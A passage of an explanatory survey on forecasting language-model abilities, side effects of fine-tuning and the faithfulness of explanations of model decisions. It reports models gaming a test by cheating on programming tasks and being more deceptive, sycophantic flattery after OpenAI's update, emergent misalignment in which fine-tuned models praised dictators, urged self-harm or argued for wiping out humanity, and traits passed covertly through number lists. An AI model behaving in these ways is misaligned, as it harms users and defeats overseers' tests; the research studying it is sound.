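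*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which performance stays discontinuous under a different measure, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic divides the total gain of 85 points by the median step of 10 points. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergence, even though the last model scored 70 points higher than the one before.

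A different explanation for sudden jumps in ability is the randomness in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and then tested them on longer sums. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token. The chance of landing in the better cluster may therefore rise gradually with model size, even though a developer who trains one model of each size sees a sudden leap. If large models behave this way, anyone forecasting their abilities could at most predict the probability that a training run will succeed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, such as word length, shifted abruptly and together. Both studies used small models, so neither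 settles how often abrupt changes occur in large ones.

### Forecasting scores

Developers can sometimes forecast a model's test score. Before GPT-4 was ready, OpenAI forecast its score on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The forecast was accurate, but it covered only problems that every one of the smaller models solved at least once in many attempts. It therefore left out the difficult case of abilities that small models don't show at all. OpenAI's GPT-4 report also describes a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

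Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho pooled existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two ways of forecasting scores for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. A one-step forecast predicts a model's score directly from its release date or training computation. A two-step forecast first estimates an overall measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers, and then converts this to a score with an S-shaped curve. Using the second method, the paper forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair,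 by the start of 2026. The leading model at that time scored about 81%. The forecast was respectable, but it concerned a whole field's progress on an existing test, which is easier to predict than what one planned model will be able to do.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use the loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, trained on a very large body of data, and treats most other techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence. Under this proposal, developers could agree on limits to the loss and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

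OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 alongside the proposal. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss. Models began to converse fluently at about 0.99 and to reason effectively step by step at about 0.91. Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and models began solving long-standing open problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, including some for which no tests exist.

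All but the last of these are matches people made after seeing the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score is a partial exception, since the researchers had picked the test beforehand. But Pachocki's own expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 supports the objection, because it gives the loss to within a few hundredths but doesn't name the abilities.

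Even the loss is hard to forecast far ahead when methods change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. A forecast that extended the earlier trend over time could therefore have been badly wrong. This does not refute scaling laws, which relate the loss to size, data and computation rather than to the date.

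The cause of the break is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its main training for two years, so it may have fixed the problem and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the later rate would not last. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact, since OpenAI measured the loss on its own code and newer models train more heavily on code.

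Anthropic replied in December that the loss does not reflect all of a model's training. A model is first trained on text, which is called pretraining, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability.

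oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives more examples. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, and yet scored only 137. Anthropic also objected that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or format the evaluation, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

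Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of models' improvement their loss does not capture. The study covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fitted a formula that predicts a model's overall ability from its release date and its loss after pretraining. At a fixed loss, ability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best such models improved. That share is uncertain, with a range of 35% to 75%, and Ivanov cautions that it may not apply to the leading closed models. Measuring the loss on web text instead of code made little difference, which weakens Ord's suspicion somewhat, although the study did not test OpenAI's models.

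In 2026 the opposite mismatch appeared, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but broader indexes of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. The loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

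Reinforcement learning may have its own scaling laws. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted the model's score after 100,000 processor-hours. But the prediction covered only the kind of problem the model was being trained on, and further training can also change a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not think to measure.

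## Can side effects of training be forecast from the training data?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones, which a bank that fine-tunes a model on its letters to customers would not expect. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They named the effect *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not want, and in these studies the word mostly refers to malicious or harmful answers.

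### Insecure code and questions about other things

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asked for help with a programming task and the answer contained a vulnerability. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model ordinary open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count.

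The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, but only 6% on 48 that it had fixed in advance. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list some of the worst answers, which told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity.

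The rate also varied between models. The original study found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and a Chinese programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the team's later results, Evans reports a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1. The version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50%.

The most informative part of the experiment was a control in which the team fine-tuned the model on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, points out that the answers in the two datasets are identical. An auditor who read only the answers could not have told which dataset would cause the misalignment.

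The control result may not hold for every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights, with 400 answers from each fine-tuned version. If anything, the order was reversed, with 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers from the versions trained on the educational code and 1.8% to 5.2% from those trained on plain insecure code.

Before publication, Betley's team surveyed other researchers to find out whether they would have expected the results. Respondents saw a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. The team reported that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would say they had expected the results. But the survey did not ask anyone to predict the effects of training from the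 dataset.

Researchers at OpenAI soon found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect, although a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

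Language models wrote nearly all of this training data, so it may not resemble what a bank would use. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned models on text written by people, it saw broad misalignment only in those that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports broad misalignment from training on people's answers to chemistry questions in an online forum. The answers that users had voted down most caused more of it than the most popular answers did.

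### A preference for cats, passed on through numbers

*Subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a reason to doubt that removing every harmful or incorrect training example is always enough to prevent side effects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything other than numbers. A second copy of the model, the student, trains on thousands of these lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before, sometimes with remarks like "Purrfect!"

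A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for cats equals a, and its number lists depend on the sum a + b. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training the teacher to prefer cats moves it to (1, 0.6), so its lists now reflect a sum of 1.6. The student trains only on those lists. Gradient descent changes both its weights equally, as in the earlier example of age and credit history, so it ends at (0.8, 0.8), with most of the teacher's preference for cats. A student that started at (0, 1.6) would already match the teacher's lists, so its preference for cats would stay at 0.

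This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that the trait generally passed only between models with the same starting weights. Other researchers have since reported transfer between different models, so shared starting weights may not be strictly necessary.

Nief and colleagues found further limits. Many developers fine-tune with *LoRA*, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

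W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the table of original weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables. α sets the size of the addition, and the *rank* r determines how many numbers B and A contain. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,500.

In one experiment, a student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on a standard opening line, present throughout the student's training, that identified the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. At rank 32, leaving this line out of the test reduced the rate to 12.9%.

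Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Their conclusion is well supported for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is also very common because it costs less than full fine-tuning. The fragility makes side effects harder to forecast. A love of cats passed on best at rank 8, a love of eagles at rank 64, and a love of dolphins not at all, and a developer could not have predicted this from the lists of numbers.

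### An update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and in early May it published an account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The new version did well on the standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead based on the results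 it had.

This side effect was much easier to foresee than the one from training on insecure code. People tend to approve of those who agree with them, so a reward based on approval was likely to encourage agreement. Sycophancy was already a familiar problem, but OpenAI had no measurement of it. The company's explanation of the cause is plausible, but it is a judgement made afterwards, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

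### Simulating training without doing it

Several groups have since tried to forecast side effects before any training takes place. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the model's own internal numbers. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, known as a hidden state. The method has four steps:

1. Run the untrained model (that is, the model before fine-tuning) on each example in the new dataset and record the hidden state at the last token, layer by layer.
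2. Average these over the whole dataset to get one list of numbers, h, for each layer.
3. Ask the model test questions, such as its favourite animal, and add a multiple of h to its hidden states while it answers. If a is the original state, the new one is a + αh. With a = (1.0, 0.5), h = (0.2, −0.1) and α = 2, it is (1.4, 0.3).
4. Count how often the answer of interest appears.

The idea is that a dataset may contain a hint too faint for a reader to notice, which shows up in the average and grows when the average is added several times over. The researchers tried this on datasets that seemed unrelated to the preferences they instilled. Keyword searches found nothing in them, and neither did GPT-4o when it read them. This table shows how often two models named the target.

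| Model and target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, pandas | not given | 23.2% | 63.4% |

The first two forecasts were good. For Reagan, and for pandas on the larger model, the method got the direction right but badly underestimated the size of the change. For New York, it forecast a small rise, but the preference nearly vanished. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without a hidden preference also cut the preference to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general. The method adds the data's average to an unchanged model, so it cannot represent such effects.

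A more basic problem is that the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In tests on Reagan, the forecast was between 15% and 19% with α at 1, and between 0% and 12% with α at 3, where the model's text began to break down. Someone who doesn't yet know the outcome can't tell which value of α is best. The figures show that the data's average contains some information about the side effect, but they overstate how well the method would forecast a new case.

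The same paper tested the insecure code and forecast that the share of unsafe answers would rise from 40.75% to 44.85%. The share rose to 45.4%. But training on secure code raised it slightly more, to 47.85%, so this test did not reproduce the contrast that made the original experiment surprising.

### Asking a forecaster to read the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set up a larger and stricter test, with more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. To find the answers, they fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per misbehaviour, 20 times each, with one misaligned option per question. They counted the misbehaviour as having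 emerged if the model chose that option significantly more often afterwards and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning produced.

Leading language models forecast side effects poorly. When they were shown 100 training examples and asked directly, their AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models that had to forecast the data's effect on themselves did slightly worse than guessing.

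The team did better by splitting the problem up. A language model searches the dataset and reports anything corrupting, and a second step turns the report into two scores. One score rates how strongly the data pushes towards the specific misbehaviour being forecast, and the other rates its strongest push towards any misbehaviour. A simple additive formula combines these scores with how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model already chose the bad option. The team fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones and on new datasets, which is the situation a developer would face.

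This forecaster had an AUC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134. Misbehaviour emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17. The forecasts are clearly informative, but a developer who relied on them would often be wrong.

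The forecasts also concern a multiple-choice test, which may not match what a model does in conversation. The team used them to remove suspicious examples from a popular chat dataset, and this often reduced the misalignment that fine-tuning caused on the test. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. All the fine-tuning sets were small, most with 1,000 examples, and none of the experiments involved reinforcement learning, which produced OpenAI's sycophantic update.

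### Forecasting what a model will memorise

Forecasts have been much more accurate for memorisation, which matters to a bank whose letters contain names and account numbers. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) counts a training text as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given the text's first 50 tokens, reproduces the next 50 exactly. It excludes texts that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning.

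In one study, researchers fine-tune a model once on a million short texts and record which ones it memorises. They also use the original model to compute several numbers for each text, including how far the text can be compressed, how poorly the model predicts it (its perplexity), how large the gradient is, and how much one training step on that text alone would lower its loss. They then train a classifier to predict memorisation from these numbers. The classifier can score the texts in a new dataset before anyone trains on them.

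With Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the AUC ranged from 0.900 for chatbot conversations to 0.999 for old books. On ordinary web text, the riskiest 1% of a new sample contained 94.6% of the texts the model went on to memorise. The model memorised about 150 in every million web texts, so a person could find about 140 of them by checking the riskiest 10,000 rather than all million. The method did worse on conversations, where the riskiest 10% contained only 37.5% of the memorised texts.

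A classifier fitted on one kind of text or one family of models also worked on others. It was less accurate for the larger models in the study, with 7 and 14 billion weights, but its AUC stayed above 0.8. Larger models also memorise more. The rate grew as the number of weights to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, so a model with ten times as many weights would memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as much.

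Memorisation is probably easier to forecast than emergent misalignment, for two reasons. A single fine-tuning run yields a million labelled cases, one for each text. A run that tests for a side effect of the whole dataset yields only one case for each behaviour somebody thought to test. Researchers also know in advance what to look for, because the memorised text is in the training data.

### Why does bad code lead to bad advice?

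If researchers understood why emergent misalignment happens, they might not need to collect thousands of examples to forecast it. They have proposed several explanations.

One explanation is that the model takes on a character. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's hidden states into potentially interpretable features. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed. The most influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. On this account, a model learns about many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on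 bad code makes a villain more prominent, along with the villain's other habits, because a villain would write such code. The educational control fits this account well, since a teacher may also write insecure code for a class.

Nadaf offers evidence that the structure behind this exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so any difference in the model's hidden states came from the description. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code.

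Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its hidden states. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the subject it was training on, and it may have prevented the broad misalignment by blocking that learning. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%. Either most of the misalignment did not depend on the directions by then, or the later removal was less effective. All the measurements come from one fairly small model.

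Giordani proposes that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training and exposes harmful answers it had already learned. In one example, a harmful answer was about as probable for the misaligned model as for the base model, which had no safety training, and much less probable for the aligned version in between. But the OpenAI team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Evans also reports the effect in models not yet trained on people's preferences. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation if the effect occurs in models with little safety training to erode. Evans hypothesizes that training rewards malice in one area and nothing discourages it elsewhere.

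Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment can be explained without a persona, as ordinary generalisation in which a model treats new prompts like the training examples they most resemble. They used the original model's hidden states to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. The pattern did not appear when a model was only instructed to be evil, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from activating a persona.

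The correlation somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result for each model. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar forecast for individual questions, also from hidden states before fine-tuning, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness scores. Both studies help predict where misalignment will show up if a dataset causes it, but not whether a new dataset will cause it.

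Li and colleagues also rewrote the datasets, turning bad advice into code and insecure code into advice while keeping the content the same. This reduced the misalignment by 52.5% on average. A theory based only on the character behind the data would not predict such a large effect from format, although a supporter could reply that a function reveals less about a person's character than a conversation does.

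Some of the facts that a theory has to explain are uncertain. The OpenAI team found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo nearly all the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a similar recovery with financial advice, and the repaired model seemed to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

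Domingues and colleagues conclude that the explanations make competing predictions that nobody can yet test against each other, because each rests on different models, data and training methods. Their benchmark gives researchers a common procedure, which measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, on subjects outside the training data, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in very different ways. One may deceive users while another insults them, and a theory that predicts only the overall rate would miss this difference. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

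### Has explaining one surprise helped to foresee the next?

The persona explanation has had some success. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests. A developer who monitored the feature would have been warned of a problem that the main test missed, but only after training the model.

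The finding that misalignment spreads through a general persona has also helped with forecasts made before training. Chen and colleagues used it to design one of their scores, which measures the strongest push towards any misbehaviour. Their formula gives this score far more weight than the score for the specific misbehaviour being forecast.

In other cases, forecasts from the training data were wrong. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features back to a million web documents and found stories about villains and domination. If the persona comes from such stories, fine-tuning on them should strengthen it and misalign the model, but it did not do so reliably. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same stories did, which again suggests that format matters. In *Alignment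 Pretraining* (2026), changing the text about AI in the first stage of training made models better behaved at first, but all four models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad datasets.

An earlier finding also failed to hold on new data. Researchers had reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets developed nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, so removing the direction found in one model might repair another. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets of bad advice, whose directions had a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also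 found that training on different subjects produces distinct personas, which differ in how the models describe themselves.

These explanations have therefore helped most with new versions of a surprise that researchers already knew about. In every question of their benchmark, Chen and colleagues name the misbehaviour to look for, but before 2025 nobody would have thought to ask whether training on insecure code leads a model to praise dictators. They have proposed, but not yet run, a harder test that would leave some kinds of misbehaviour out when fitting the forecaster and then check whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.

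## Do explanations of a single decision show what the model weighed?

An applicant whom a bank has refused may ask why. Nobody can read the reasons off the weights of a large neural network, even after the decision, when the application, the weights and the score are fixed and the bank can rerun the model as often as it likes. Lenders that need reasons, sometimes because the law requires them, therefore use a separate method to explain the decision afterwards.

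An explanation is *faithful* if it names what determined the output. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that it can be enough to identify one aspect of the model that led to the output, such as a critically influential value. An applicant who is told they were refused because of "two missed payments" can't tell from the wording whether that explanation is faithful.

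### Four ways to explain a refusal

*LIME*, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model near one input. The software makes many altered copies of the application and runs them through the bank's model, f. Each copy z gets a weight π(z), which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. The software then looks for a short additive formula, g, that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. The coefficients in g are the explanation. If g adds 0.1 to the risk for each missed payment, missed payments raise the score for applications like this one. Mittelstadt stresses that such an approximation holds only for a "slice" of the model, and that keeping the formula simple may mean losing either insight or coverage.

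*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP method (2017) made them popular for explaining models. The value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from a comparison group, such as the training data. The last bracket is the change in output from adding input i to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. A form with 20 fields has more than 500,000 such sets for each input, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

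A gradient map shows the slope of the output with respect to each input, meaning how steeply the output changes as that input changes. For an image, this gives one number per pixel, which people usually view as a heatmap. A variant called *integrated gradients* averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies each input's average slope by the change in that input from the baseline to the actual image.

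A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in 2017. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a risk score above 0.5 and an applicant scores 0.55. If each missed payment adds 0.1 and each extra 10,000 of income subtracts 0.05, the applicant would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment or with 10,000 more income. Anyone with access to the model can check either statement by running it once. Both are true, so the bank has to choose which one to put in the letter.

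### One applicant, several correct answers

Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady job and a guarantor, and this applicant has both. Removing either one changes the output from 1 (yes) to 0 (no), so each input scores 1. A more lenient model approves anyone with at least one of the two. Removing one input now changes nothing, so each scores 0, even though the model would reject an applicant with neither.

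Shapley values average what each input adds over both orders in which the two inputs can be added. In the strict model, the job adds 0 if it is added before the guarantor and 1 if it is added after, which averages 0.5. In the lenient model, the job adds 1 if it is added before the guarantor and 0 if it is added after, which also averages 0.5. The guarantor's values are the same, so the two models have identical Shapley values even though their rules differ.

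LIME can give either result. If it counts all four combinations of job and guarantor equally, the best-fitting formula gives each input a weight of 0.5 in both models. If it counts almost only the copies that differ from the applicant in one respect, the weights approach 1 for the strict model and 0 for the lenient one.

To calculate gradients, we can write the strict model as job × guarantor and the lenient one as job + guarantor − job × guarantor, where 1 means present and 0 means absent.

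| Method | Strict model (both needed) | Lenient model (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| LIME, close copies only | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| LIME, all copies equal | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | lose either one | lose both |

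All of these results are correct. Removal measures the effect of changing one thing, while Shapley values divide up the whole difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for an applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor. An applicant who read 0.5 as "losing my guarantor would have halved my chances" would be wrong about both models.

### Heatmaps from random networks, and other tests

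In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal under this test. Maps from plain gradients did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines, hardly changed. Some methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. People may have found these maps convincing because they showed the outline of the object, which is also where a person would look.

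Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that when the test randomizes only the later layers, strongly active neurons in earlier layers probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure. Their objection makes the test a poor way to rank methods whose heatmaps change by different amounts, but it is a weaker defense of a method whose heatmaps barely change.

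In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can manipulate LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The team built classifiers that discriminated by race or gender on real people's records but not on artificial ones. The explanations then often named a harmless input as the most important. The deception worked more consistently against LIME than against SHAP. An honest bank has no reason to build such a model, so the experiment is weak evidence about errors in explanations of ordinary models. It matters most to a regulator who relies on explanations that the bank supplies.

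Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how to rank them, and even whether an input raised or lowered the model's output. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met such disagreements in their work, and tended to settle them with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best. Some disagreement is to be expected, as the example of the job and the guarantor shows. But a person who chooses a method by habit has not decided which question to answer, and a bank could choose whichever explanation it liked.

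### A proof about what the scores can tell

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of feature attribution methods can do no better than guessing at the basic task of predicting, from an input's score, how the output would respond if that input changed somewhat. An applicant needs such a prediction to learn whether a higher income would help, and a doctor needs one to learn whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

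The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output for the comparison group. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score the method would give it for its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as a reason to trust these methods.

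A model with one input shows how the proof works. Suppose the model calculates risk from income alone, this applicant's risk is 0.5, and the average for the comparison group is 0.3. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, whatever the curve looks like near the applicant. If risk falls as income rises near the applicant, a raise would reduce the applicant's risk. If the curve were changed so that risk rose with income there, and adjusted far away to keep the average at 0.3, a raise would increase the applicant's risk, but the score would still be 0.2. If the curve instead changed only far from the applicant, so that the average became 0.7, the score would change to −0.2, although a raise would have the same effect as before. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

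Any rule that uses only the score will therefore treat some pairs of models alike when it should tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

*Sensitivity* is the rate at which the rule correctly detects the behaviour in question, such as a risk that rises with income, and *specificity* is the rate at which it correctly rules that behaviour out. Each is the lowest rate across all the models the rule might be applied to. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

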